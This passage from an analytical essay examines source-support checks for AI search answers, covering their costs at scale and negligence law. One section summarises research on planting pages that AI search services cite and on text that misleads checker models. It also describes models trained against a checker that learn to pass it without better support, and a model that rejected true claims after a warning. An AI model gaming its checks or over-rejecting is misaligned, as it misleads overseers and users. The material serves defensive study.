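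A provider can test text for more than support, although the reply is right that truth takes much more work to check. A program can also compare the dates of pages, look for contradictions between them, and test whether all the claims about a company come from pages about that company. It can list the warnings on the source page and look for each one in the answer. These tests would catch many of the errors described above, but not a false source that no other fetched page contradicts.

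Checking an answer against its source works well against defamation when the assistant has invented the accusation. Nobody had reported twelve illnesses, and comparing the answer with the notice exposes the invention. The check helps much less when a source does make the accusation. In English and American law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as if they had made it first, so copying a source faithfully is not in itself a defence. The check also does little for a firm that the assistant has confused with another, as happened to the publisher in Munich.

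The reply is weakest for health answers. Xu and colleagues found that health had the highest support rate of any category, 94.8%, though the sample was only 74 overviews. A high rate suggests that few facts were invented, but the liver test ranges could have passed the same check. A provider that wants to prevent bodily harm would also need to look for missing warnings and be careful about what it deletes.

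Financial answers suit the check better, because the source often determines the fact. A bank's page determines the interest rate it offers, and a tax authority's page is usually the best evidence of this year's allowance. The main danger is an old page, since last year's allowance would pass a check against last year's page. If a provider used only current pages from the institution concerned, a passed check would come close to showing that the answer is true.

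## How checkers fail when someone tries to deceive them

A rival of the oat bar company could publish a page claiming that the bars had made twelve people ill. If an assistant repeated the claim and linked to the page, a source-support checker would correctly pass the claim, because the page supports it. Wording in a source can also mislead the checker into reaching the wrong verdict. And a checker can become unreliable without anyone trying to deceive it, when a provider trains its model to pass the check and the model learns to write answers that score well but are no better supported.

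### Planted pages on live search services

Early work on planted text used fixed databases. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a database of millions. The language model then gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. The defences they tried, such as flagging text with improbable wording, were not enough. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a single false text per question was effective. Both teams put their texts straight into the database, whereas someone who plants a web page needs a search engine to find it and rank it highly.

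Getting AI search services to cite a planted article is not very hard. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten live services in March and April 2026. The researchers made up a concept, published articles about it from ordinary accounts on public websites, and asked the services about it every day. Eight of the ten cited an article within a week. Counting each service's answers from the day it first cited an article, 63% cited the articles and 32% repeated a made-up detail from them. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, repeated such details in 66% of its answers, Grok in 53%, ChatGPT in 10%, Google's AI search in 6% and Perplexity in none, though each of these rates is based on only 20 to 35 answers.

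Answers about a made-up concept are easy to manipulate because no other page contradicts the planted ones. On a matter of opinion that people had already written about, only three services cited the planted articles, and 3.5% of their answers repeated a planted detail. A small food company is probably closer to the made-up concept, since few pages other than its own discuss it. Doubao still cited the articles about the made-up concept four days after the researchers had taken them down, so deleting planted pages doesn't end the problem at once.

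Companies sell this kind of placement as "generative engine optimization". Liu, Hong and colleagues paid one company $14 to promote a fictitious research topic. The company published 13 posts in under half an hour, and within another hour Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its contents.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, measured how often AI assistants cite one such network. They traced 1,985 accounts that had published about 466,000 promotional articles on three Chinese platforms, then asked nine Chinese and American assistants questions that the articles targeted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Adding apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%. Counting every page that names the network's client raises it to 20%, but that includes honest coverage. For Google's AI Overviews, the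 three figures were 2%, 3% and 13%. All these shares would be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence.

The network's articles called one client, a bicycle brand, the "king" of a traditional ranking of manufacturers. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated this ranking in two of three answers and cited pages that contained it, so a support check would have passed both. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. A good model can therefore detect some planted claims by assessing whether its sources are reliable, but a support check doesn't do this.

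### Judging sources by reputation

A provider that trusts reputable sites more can still be deceived, because it can't tell from a site's reputation who wrote a particular page. Liu, Hong and colleagues found that between six and ten of the ten sites each service cited most often let ordinary users publish. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the account's history as well as the site. Many accounts in the network had names like those of news outlets, but the median account on one platform had nine followers. Neither team tested whether such signals would keep planted pages out of answers.

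Existing tests of reputation scores are not very encouraging. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gave hostile documents low reputation scores in advance and acknowledges that some success was to be expected from this design. Even so, on two of its ten test questions, the method did worse than a search that ignored reputation.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) illustrates how much harmless material a blunt rule would discard, though it concerns AI agents' stored memory rather than web pages. Planting false entries that made up 1.2% of the memory cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. All the false entries were labeled "untrusted", so a rule that dropped every untrusted entry would have removed them. But in a more realistic version of the test, about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless. On the web, the equivalent rule would exclude every forum post and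 customer review, including a customer's first report of falling ill.

### Judging sources by agreement

A provider can also require sources to agree with each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question from each page separately. An entailment model compares the answers in pairs, and the system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one whose pages the search engine ranked higher.

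Suppose a search about the oat bars returns five pages. Three honest pages report no illnesses, and two planted by the rival report twelve. The system keeps the three honest pages and discards the false claim. If the rival plants three of the five pages, the system keeps the planted ones instead. It would also discard a hospital's correct report if every other page still repeated the company's denial.

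If the entailment model made no mistakes, the method would keep all the honest pages and no others whenever honest pages were in the majority. For a model that makes mistakes, Shen and colleagues assume in their proof that at most a fifth of the pages are planted, and the protection approaches certainty only as the number of pages grows. Their entailment model was right on about 91% of ordinary test pairs and 70% of deliberately difficult ones.

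Agreement between pages is also weak evidence if they have a common origin. In the bicycle campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles for one client. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of apparent agreement by planting pages in the search results of 13 models. The models recommended the planted product or service in 0% to 31% of cases. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, the rate was 39% with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three different sources that agreed. Repeating the same source made no difference.

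Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much extra sources matter. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), AI agents marked false claims as verified in 78% of cases when several connected publishers carried them and in 75% when only one did. One publisher was already so persuasive that the others could add little.

Telling a model that its sources are copies does not reliably help. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), four language models judged news claims. When three outlets carried copies of one report, the models accepted the claim in 71% to 100% of cases. A note explaining that the copies shared one source left two models at 74% and 82% and lowered a third from 100% to 79%. With the note, the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected every claim, including the true ones, apparently because it treated the note as a warning and stopped weighing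 the evidence.

A sounder method is to count origins instead of pages. Under the grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), two reposts of a press release count as one source, but two reporters who each gathered facts about the same event count as two. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated what happens when 16 reports share a single origin. A program that treated the reports as independent gave ranges that contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a program that tracked the origin.

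On the web, a provider has to infer an article's origin from clues, and Tang and colleagues found some good ones. For example, when an article reappeared on another platform under the same title, it did so within an hour about half the time. This pattern continued after a Chinese television programme exposed the trade in March 2026. But the share of articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% to 18% between December 2025 and September 2026, so a filter trained to recognise rankings would have missed much of the later material.

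Warning the model about manipulation also helps somewhat. Chen, Ren and colleagues told three models to examine sources, compare them and look for signs of tampering. The success rate of planted pages fell from 31% to 25% for one model, from 20% to 13% for another and from 17% to 6% for the third. However, suspicion can also make a model less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted product, but when the researchers asked it ten questions about add-ons for a real AI assistant, without planting any pages, it gave no useful answers. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but recommended a fictitious add-on in all ten cases once the researchers planted pages about it.

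### Text that misleads the checker

An LLM judge is the same kind of model as the one that writes answers, so text that sways one may sway the other. The most direct method is to hide an instruction to the model in a web page, but Chen, Ren and colleagues found that this had an average success rate of only 0.3% against models writing answers. False statements of fact in the same places succeeded 2.4% of the time on average, and 18% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. Models seem to have learned to ignore commands in a web page, but they still treat its claims as evidence. There is less evidence on judges themselves, though Liu, Hong and colleagues cite earlier work by Alaofi and colleagues in which a page's wording could sway a language model's judgment of the page's relevance.

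Entailment models and similarity scores don't follow instructions, but text that merely resembles the right source can mislead them. Ding and colleagues tested this with 1,309 sentences from answers to factual questions. They mixed the passages belonging to each sentence's question with the five passages from other questions that shared the most words with the sentence. A scorer failed on a sentence if it ranked one of these five above every passage that belonged.

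| Scoring method | Fooled |
|---|---|
| Shared words | 22.5% |
| Similarity of meaning | 6.6% |
| Both combined | 8.1% |
| General entailment model | 41.5% |

The entailment model's figure comes from a smaller sample, on which the first two methods scored almost the same as on the full set. The model did poorly partly because the sentences often combined several passages, so no single passage implied them. On another collection, where answers stayed closer to one passage, it put a wrong passage first in about 5% of cases, compared with 11.5% for shared words and 0.5% for similarity of meaning.

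Nobody tried to deceive these scorers in the test, which measured how well they found the right passage, not how well they judged whether it supported the sentence. The low rate for similarity of meaning therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker, who could change a number or a name and leave the rest of the meaning intact.

Using a checker from a different model family is a common precaution, and some evidence supports it. After planted pages had misled models on questions about consumer technology, Chen, Ren and colleagues asked the same models to rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. Their average rating was 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the same answers from GPT-5.4-mini, which had not been told about the attack. When the attack had failed, the two ratings differed by only 0.05. The models therefore rated their own answers much too highly in the cases where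 an outside check mattered most, although the ratings measured credibility rather than whether sources supported the answers.

Checkers from two model families can still make the same mistake. When Ding and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, the two models agreed with each other far more than with people. If two checkers each miss 10% of unsupported claims and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But text that exploits a weakness they share will get past both about as often as it gets past one. Adding reviewers can run into the same problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents that read the same material accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left it to a judge with access to the original material.

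### Models trained to pass the check

A provider could reward its model during training whenever the checker passes a claim. This is a sensible way to reduce unsupported claims, but it also rewards the model for errors the checker misses.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. In 80 of these it has invented a detail, and the checker catches 95% of them. The other 20 are overstatements, such as writing "its oat bars" when the source says only two batches, and the checker catches 20% of them. It flags 80 of the 100 in total. Now suppose that training nearly stops the model from inventing details but makes it overstate more often. It now produces 8 inventions and 92 overstatements, and the checker flags 26. The provider sees flags fall by about two thirds, but the model still makes 100 unsupported claims, and the checker misses 74% of them, up from 20%.

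It is uncertain how much models trained against a checker learn to exploit it in practice. Ding and colleagues list several projects that train models with rewards for well-supported citations, and note that scores for whole answers have proved hard to raise. That suggests that models don't learn to exploit a checker quickly. But only a comparison with human verdicts before and after training can show whether people would agree with the scores that do improve. A provider that trains against its own checker should have to produce that comparison before it relies on the checker's results.

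The same problem can arise without training if a provider adjusts its settings to raise a score. In Bal and Puhan's test, for example, the faithfulness score was highest for answers written without sources.

One defence is to keep a second checker out of training and use it only for testing. Another is to have people read a random sample of the claims that passed. In the example above, ignoring false alarms, a sample of 300 passed claims would contain about 7 unsupported ones before training and 23 afterwards. That sample is too small to measure a miss rate precisely, but it would detect a change this large.

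Random sampling is much less useful against a planted page. If 1,000 of a service's 10 million answers repeat the rival's claim about the oat bars, a sample of 300 answers has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. The bar maker would find the claim sooner by searching for its own name.

### Errors that someone has a reason to cause

A provider that is sued over a false answer might show that its checker misses only 20% of unsupported claims. That figure describes errors that models make by accident. Someone trying to cause a particular error can watch the service's answers and try again after each failure. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting past the checker, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 89%. The miss rate also doesn't apply when a planted page states the false claim outright, because the checker is then correct to mark the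 claim as supported.

People can have a large financial incentive to manipulate AI answers. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as an American football player and defraud dozens of women of $1.3 million, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. Some people do it for no money. Reddit users planted a story that Vice President Vance had bitten President Trump and given him rabies, and AI search tools presented it as true, according to Antipov's *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (2026), a Russian news report.

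A duty of care covers foreseeable harm, and a provider would struggle to argue that planted pages were unforeseeable. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST has listed data poisoning among the risks of generative AI since 2024.

The provider's better argument is that the person who planted the page is the wrongdoer and that no proven defence would have stopped the attack. This argument has some merit. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) credits only 2 of 56 works on defences with overall protection against queries that are unknown in advance or that adapt to earlier results. Researchers also usually test a defence against an attacker who doesn't respond to it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework* describes a filter that suppressed planted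 text until the attacker changed about 1% of the characters, which restored most of the attack's success.

But this argument helps a provider only if reasonable precautions would have missed the deception. It is much weaker if the planted pages had nearly identical titles and appeared within an hour of each other, or if the bar maker had already complained about them. To decide whether the provider took enough care, a court would need to know how the service performs when someone is paid to deceive it.

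## What checking costs at the scale of a search engine

Checking every AI answer on Google with the cheapest decision model would cost roughly $90 million a year at list prices. A large general model would cost about $10 billion. If that model compared every claim separately with several full web pages, the bill would be about a trillion dollars. All these estimates come from one formula:

daily cost = answers per day × checks per answer × tokens per check × price per token

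Liu and colleagues recorded how many tokens each of their judges used on the 2,675 RAGTruth answers and multiplied by list prices. Checking the whole set cost $0.09 with Perplexity's decision model, or about $0.00003 per check, and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol, or about $0.004 per check. Perplexity's model costs $0.02 per million tokens, so an average check used about 1,700 tokens for the instructions, the source and the answer. gpt-6-sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

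Checking a billion answers a day, once each, would cost about $34,000 a day ($12 million a year) with Perplexity's model and $4.1 million a day ($1.5 billion a year) with gpt-6-sol.

### How many answers there are to check

Google handles over five trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day, according to its marketing site, Think with Google. That figure is probably too low by now. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* dates it to 2025 and adds that for almost nine years before that, Google had confirmed only "at least 2 trillion". In October 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

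Estimates of how many searches bring up an AI Overview vary more. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives 43% from the traffic analysts Similarweb and 48% from their competitor Semrush. Those shares would mean 5.9 to 6.6 billion overviews a day, while the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues measured on trending queries would mean only 1.9 billion. Timing may explain some of the gap, since Similarweb's own figure had recently been about 15%. The higher estimates are at least plausible. Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, so 6 billion a day would be two or three per user.

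Google's chat-style search, AI Mode, accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). That adds about 0.9 billion answers a day, for a total of about 7 billion, which the estimates below use. If the true total is closer to 2 billion, every yearly cost falls by about 70%.

A chat assistant has fewer answers to check, because it often answers without searching. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If ChatGPT ran a search to answer 14% of them, as OpenAI's model did in Amani and colleagues' test, it would have 350 million answers a day to check. Checking them would cost about $4 million a year with Perplexity's model and $520 million with gpt-6-sol.

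### Single claims, whole pages and a provider's own chips

The yearly cost for Google's 7 billion answers a day depends heavily on what each check reads:

| Method | Perplexity's model | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer against short passages | $0.09 billion | $10 billion |
| Each of 13 claims against short passages | $1.1 billion | $140 billion |
| Whole answer against three full pages | $0.8 billion | $80 billion |
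| Each of 13 claims against three full pages | $10 billion | $1,000 billion |

The figure of 13 claims is the average in Xu and colleagues' audit. Three pages is a conservative estimate, since Pew Research Center found that 88% of Google's AI summaries in March 2025 cited three or more sources. The page length of 5,000 tokens is an assumption.

The method in the last row is wasteful because the model reads the same three pages 13 times. A provider could list all 13 claims in a single request, which would cost little more than the third row. It could also check sentence by sentence instead of claim by claim. Pew's median summary had 67 words, or perhaps four sentences, so this would take about four checks.

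List prices may also be higher than what a company with its own data centres would pay. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that several support detectors took between 53 and 198 milliseconds per RAGTruth answer on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. In a grounding probe, a language model reads the source, the question and the answer once, and a simple formula turns the model's internal activity into a probability that the answer is unsupported. The method is fast because the model doesn't write anything, and writing takes up much of a language model's time.

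Seven billion answers a day is about 81,000 a second. A detector that takes 81 milliseconds per answer, as one in the test did, would need about 6,600 chips running all the time. At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip per hour, they would cost $87 million a year, almost exactly what Perplexity's model would cost at its list price. The provider would need extra chips for the busiest hours, but using newer chips or processing answers in batches would reduce the number. Full pages would be a problem for this method, because Rathmayr and colleagues cut off any text beyond 4,096 tokens.

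Chips are also scarce. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google was still "supply constrained", so Google might otherwise be renting the chips that check search answers to cloud customers. But he also said that the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch.

A judge model rereads the sources used to write the answer and usually writes less than the answering model. If a provider used the same model for both jobs and checked each answer once, its cost per answer would therefore at most roughly double. With a small checker, the cost would rise by a few percent or less.

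### Delay and streaming

In Liu and colleagues' test, a check took 0.34 seconds on average with Perplexity's model and 2.0 seconds with gpt-6-sol, including the time to send the request over the internet. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, also measured the slow cases, using a mix of judging tasks. jev's median time was 0.15 seconds, and 5% of its verdicts took longer than 0.24 seconds. For the large general model GPT-6 Astra, the median was 1.89 seconds, and 5% took longer than 3.86 seconds.

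When 13 claim checks run at once, the delay is the time taken by the slowest check rather than the sum of all 13. If each check independently has a 5% chance of being slow, about half of all answers will include at least one slow check. A typical answer would then be delayed by about a quarter of a second with jev and nearly four seconds with Astra.

Streaming makes the delay more noticeable. Chat assistants usually display an answer as the model writes it, but a check of the whole answer can't start until the model finishes. Suppose the model takes three seconds to write an answer and the reader normally sees the first words after half a second. If the provider holds the answer back until the check is done, the reader sees nothing for 3.3 seconds when Perplexity's model does the checking, or 5 seconds when gpt-6-sol does.

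The provider could instead hold back one sentence at a time. If the first sentence takes a second to write, the reader sees it after about 1.3 seconds, and the model writes the second sentence while the checker reads the first. This requires several checks per answer instead of one, and the checker can't use later sentences as context.

The provider could instead show the answer at once and withdraw any sentence that fails the check. That keeps the service fast, but a reader may already have seen the sentence about the twelve people who fell ill, or taken a screenshot of it, and a voice assistant can't withdraw a sentence it has spoken.

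Some detectors are fast enough to run while an answer is streaming, but they don't check whether a source supports it. In *PARALLAX* (2026), only one method was both faster than 10 milliseconds and better than chance. It used the probabilities that the model had assigned to its own words, and added about 2 milliseconds. Because it doesn't read the source, it could easily pass a claim that the model made confidently after misreading the source.

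The delay from checking is less of a problem for a search engine than for a chat assistant, because a search engine can show the ordinary links immediately and add the AI overview once the check is complete.

### Sending doubtful answers to a second model

A cascade, which passes a cheap checker's doubtful answers to a second model, costs less than using a strong judge on everything. The average cost is

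cost per answer = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

In Liu and colleagues' best cascade for checking source support, Perplexity's model passed a fifth of the answers on to jev. The cascade cost $0.051 per 1,000 answers, 1.25% of gpt-6-sol's $4.10, and its average delay was 0.40 seconds. On three of the five kinds of error the researchers studied, cascades matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. Checking Google's 7 billion answers a day with the source-support cascade would cost about $130 million a year.

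This price is only possible because both models are cheap decision models. If Perplexity's model passed the same fifth of answers to gpt-6-sol, the formula gives a cost of about $0.85 per 1,000 answers, or $2.2 billion a year, which is 21% of the cost of using gpt-6-sol on every answer.

Li and colleagues tested a cascade of this more expensive kind, with jev first and Astra second. The task was to choose the better of two responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about source checking. jev passed 31% of the pairs to Astra, and the cascade was slightly more accurate than Astra alone and cost 41% as much. In a live run, the median time fell from 2.10 to 0.27 seconds, although doubtful pairs still waited for both models. On two harder sets of tasks, jev passed 74% of the pairs to Astra, and the cascade saved only a quarter of the cost. A provider can therefore expect smaller savings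 on difficult subjects such as medicine.

A cascade also never passes the first model's confident errors to the second model. Li and colleagues cite a test by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other language models repeated nearly all of jev's most confident errors, so passing those errors to them would not have helped much. In do Rosario and Atef's test of source support, passing claims on at random worked as well as choosing them by jev's confidence. A provider would have to test a cascade on its own answers before relying on it. Li and colleagues found that about 100 labelled examples, which cost very little, and a cautious rule for setting the threshold cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

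### What the price per token leaves out

For the cheapest checkers, false alarms may cost more than the checks. If 30% of Google's 7 billion daily answers are unsupported and the checkers make errors at the same rates as on RAGTruth, Perplexity's model would wrongly flag about 160 million supported answers a day, and gpt-6-sol about 1.4 billion.

The value of a lost answer to the provider is uncertain. Google Search and related services earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, which works out at about 5 cents per search. A search without an overview still shows links and advertisements, so the loss is probably much smaller. If each wrongly withheld answer lost Google 1 cent, using Perplexity's model would cost it about $570 million a year in lost answers, more than six times the price of the checks. For gpt-6-sol, the loss would be about $5 billion, or half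 the price of its checks. Neither figure includes the loss to readers, for example when the check removes a correct warning about nuts.

Repairs can also cost more than the checks. Perplexity's model would flag about 1.6 billion answers a day, rightly or wrongly. If rewriting each one cost about as much as a check by gpt-6-sol, the rewrites would cost $2.4 billion a year. Deleting the claims that failed the check, or showing only links, takes almost no computing.

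Some checks also fail to produce a verdict. The LLM judge that Ding and colleagues tried cost about 100 times as much as the small automatic scorers, and it returned no usable score for 15% of the items. At 7 billion answers a day, the same failure rate would leave about a billion without a verdict. For each one, the provider would have to pay for another attempt, withhold the answer or publish it unchecked.

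People could not review 1.6 billion flags a day, because even at one minute each that would take more than 3 million full-time reviewers. Staff could handle appeals from website owners and companies who think the service has misrepresented them or wrongly removed something. At 20,000 appeals a day and $10 per appeal, this would cost $73 million a year, almost as much as checking every answer with Perplexity's model.

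### Checking only some answers

A provider could limit the check to answers that are more likely to cause serious harm, such as those about health, money, or named people and companies. If these made up a tenth of all answers, gpt-6-sol could check them for about $1 billion a year.

The group could be much larger, especially if it includes every answer that names a company. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports daily tracking of searches for brand names. For most of September, about 27% of these searches returned an AI Overview. The share reached 90.5% on 27 September and then stayed above 80%. DemandSphere sells this kind of tracking, and its keywords may not be typical, but the change suggests that the number of answers about companies can rise very quickly.

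The provider also needs a way to pick out the sensitive answers, and the question alone may not be enough. Someone who asks where to buy oat bars could get an answer about a recall and twelve sick customers. A classifier would have to read the answer, which might take 200 tokens and cost about $10 million a year at the price of Perplexity's model. With that model as the checker, checking only the sensitive answers would save less than $80 million, so it would be simpler to check everything, but selective checking makes much more sense with an expensive checker.

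Caching can save money on popular searches. If a service shows the same stored answer to a million people, one check is enough. The provider has to check again when the answer or the source changes. Otherwise, it could keep using a verdict based on the oat bar company's old notice after that notice has been changed or removed. If the model writes a new answer each time, the provider can't reuse the old verdict, though it may get a discount for having the model reread the same source text. Caching probably helps less in AI Mode, where Goodwin reports that the average number of prompts per session more than doubled between January and October. Follow-up questions depend on what came before them, so fewer conversations will be identical.

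Caching saves little on rare searches, such as those for a small food company, but checking them costs little because there are so few.

Checking answers only after a complaint would be cheapest. Even a million complaints a day would cost only $1.5 million a year to check with gpt-6-sol, and the main expense would be the staff who handle them. But this wouldn't help people who had already relied on the answer. The bar maker might not notice the false sentence for weeks, and a reader with a nut allergy may fall ill before learning of the error.

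A provider can also use a complaint to decide which later answers to check. If 1,000 answers a day mention the bar maker, gpt-6-sol could check them all for about $4 a day, or $1,500 a year. The provider could then watch for the same false claim in different words, which it could not do by just deleting one stored answer.

The main options for Google's estimated 7 billion answers a day compare as follows, at one check per answer against short passages:

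| Plan | Yearly price of checks |
|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol, after one million complaints a day | $1.5 million |
| Perplexity's model on everything | $86 million |
| Perplexity's model, with a fifth passed to jev | $130 million |
| Perplexity's model on everything, plus gpt-6-sol on a sensitive tenth | $1.1 billion |
| Perplexity's model, with a fifth passed to gpt-6-sol | $2.2 billion |
| gpt-6-sol on everything | $10 billion |

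### Whether cost could justify having no check

At its third-quarter pace, Google's search business earns about $250 billion a year. Checking with Perplexity's model would cost 0.03% of that, and checking every answer with gpt-6-sol would cost about 4%. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion that quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, so Google could reply that it has no spare cash. But the cash went into $51.4 billion of capital spending, which was mostly a choice to expand. At that rate, Alphabet spends enough in about four hours to pay for a year of the cheapest check.

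Small providers can't easily claim that they can't afford checking either, because its cost depends on the number of answers. A service with a million answers a day would pay about $12,000 a year for Perplexity's model. Fixed costs would matter more to a service of that size. If people had to read 5,000 claims to measure the checker's miss rate, at three minutes per claim and $40 an hour, that would add $10,000.

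Cost alone therefore can't justify having no check, though it could justify refusing the most thorough kind. A large judge that compared every claim separately with three full pages would cost about four times what Google's search business earns. Between these extremes, a provider's best objection is that a cheap check still misses many unsupported claims and a stricter one blocks too many good answers. A provider can only make that objection convincingly if it has measured the checker's error rates.

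## How negligence law would judge a provider that does not check

American negligence law probably doesn't require a provider to check every answer against its sources. It might well require a check on accusations against named people and companies, especially after one of them complains. No American court seems to have ruled on this yet. Negligence is mostly common law, which judges develop from earlier decisions, so any prediction has to start from cases about other subjects.

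### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore since the day before, so nobody on board noticed the leak in time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

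B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, but doing so shows which assumptions matter.

A checker prevents only some of the harm, so the right-hand side has to shrink accordingly. If it catches a share c of the unsupported answers, the test becomes

B < c × P × L

Suppose Google gives 7 billion AI answers a day, 30% of them are unsupported, and one unsupported answer in ten million injures someone, at an average loss of $10,000. Those answers would cause 210 injuries a day and about $770 million of harm a year. The last two assumptions are guesses, because nobody has measured how often these answers injure people.

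Perplexity's decision model caught 68.5% of the unsupported answers in Liu and colleagues' test, so it would prevent about $525 million of this harm. If each good answer it wrongly withholds costs 1 cent, its burden would be about $660 million a year, mostly from those lost answers. On these figures, the burden exceeds the harm prevented, so a reasonable provider could leave the check out. Comparing the burden with the whole $770 million of harm, instead of the part the check would prevent, would give the opposite result.

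The answer changes if the provider checks only the tenth of answers that concern health, money, or named people and companies. Assume that this tenth causes nine tenths of the harm, and ignore the small cost of picking those answers out:

| Precaution | Yearly burden | Harm prevented | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's model on every answer | $660 million | $525 million | No |
| gpt-6-sol on every answer | $15.6 billion | $720 million | No |
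| Perplexity's model on the sensitive tenth | $66 million | $470 million | Yes |
| gpt-6-sol on the sensitive tenth | $1.6 billion | $650 million | No |

The third row would still pass if the harm were only a fifth as large, but it is much more sensitive to false alarms. On specialists' questions, checkers wrongly flagged 30% to 40% of supported claims. A false-alarm rate of 35% for whole answers would raise the cost of lost answers in that row to about $630 million, more than the harm prevented. A provider that declined to run a poor checker on medical answers could therefore have a good defence, provided it had measured how poor the checker was.

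After a complaint, the cost of checking is now well below the expected harm. Once the oat bar company writes to say that no one fell ill, the provider knows that its model has made this mistake and may repeat it. Checking 1,000 answers a day about the company with gpt-6-sol would cost $1,500 a year, and losing some good answers might cost another $1,000. One cancelled supermarket order could cost the company more than that.

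### Why common practice is not the last word

A court could find a provider negligent even if its competitors don't check either. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio. The court found that with one, they would have heard the forecasts, and a prudent master would then have taken shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that the courts decide in the end what care requires.

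Hand also noted that a suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. Source checks meet the cost condition more easily than the reliability condition. Google and AWS sell them to other businesses. A plaintiff could use this to show that a check is practical, though not that it would work on a search engine's answers.

Industry custom still counts as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If most providers checked accusations against their sources and one did not, a jury could reasonably ask why. But a new industry may have no settled custom, and any custom could be hard to prove because companies seldom publish what they do between generating an answer and displaying it.

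### Volokh's argument that a missing check can be a design fault

In American product liability law, a person who challenges a product's design normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have made the product safer without spoiling it. In 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh applied this idea to false statements by chatbots in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. He suggested that a company might be negligent if it failed to check that quotations in its program's answers were real. If that proved impossible, the program could stop using quotation marks, since readers take them to mean that the words are real.

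Volokh's other proposal was an automatic recheck of accusations. When he asked GPT-4 for American law professors convicted of crimes, its answer included one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism. He asked for more detail, and the reply contained an apology and a statement that there were no such allegations. Most users wouldn't ask the second question, so he suggested that the software submit it for them whenever an answer seemed to contain an allegation of misconduct.

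The source-support check is a better candidate than either. Chatbots in 2023 answered largely from memory, so checking a quotation meant searching the training data. A system that fetches web pages already has the text to check the quotation against. The check also provides evidence for a second look at the answer. The model in Bronder's experiments needed evidence before it would change an answer.

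Volokh expected some of these claims to fail, for instance because the alternative was infeasible or made the program much less useful. But he thought that never having considered the risk would count against a company. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 covered hate speech, self-harm and attack planning, but did not mention defamation.

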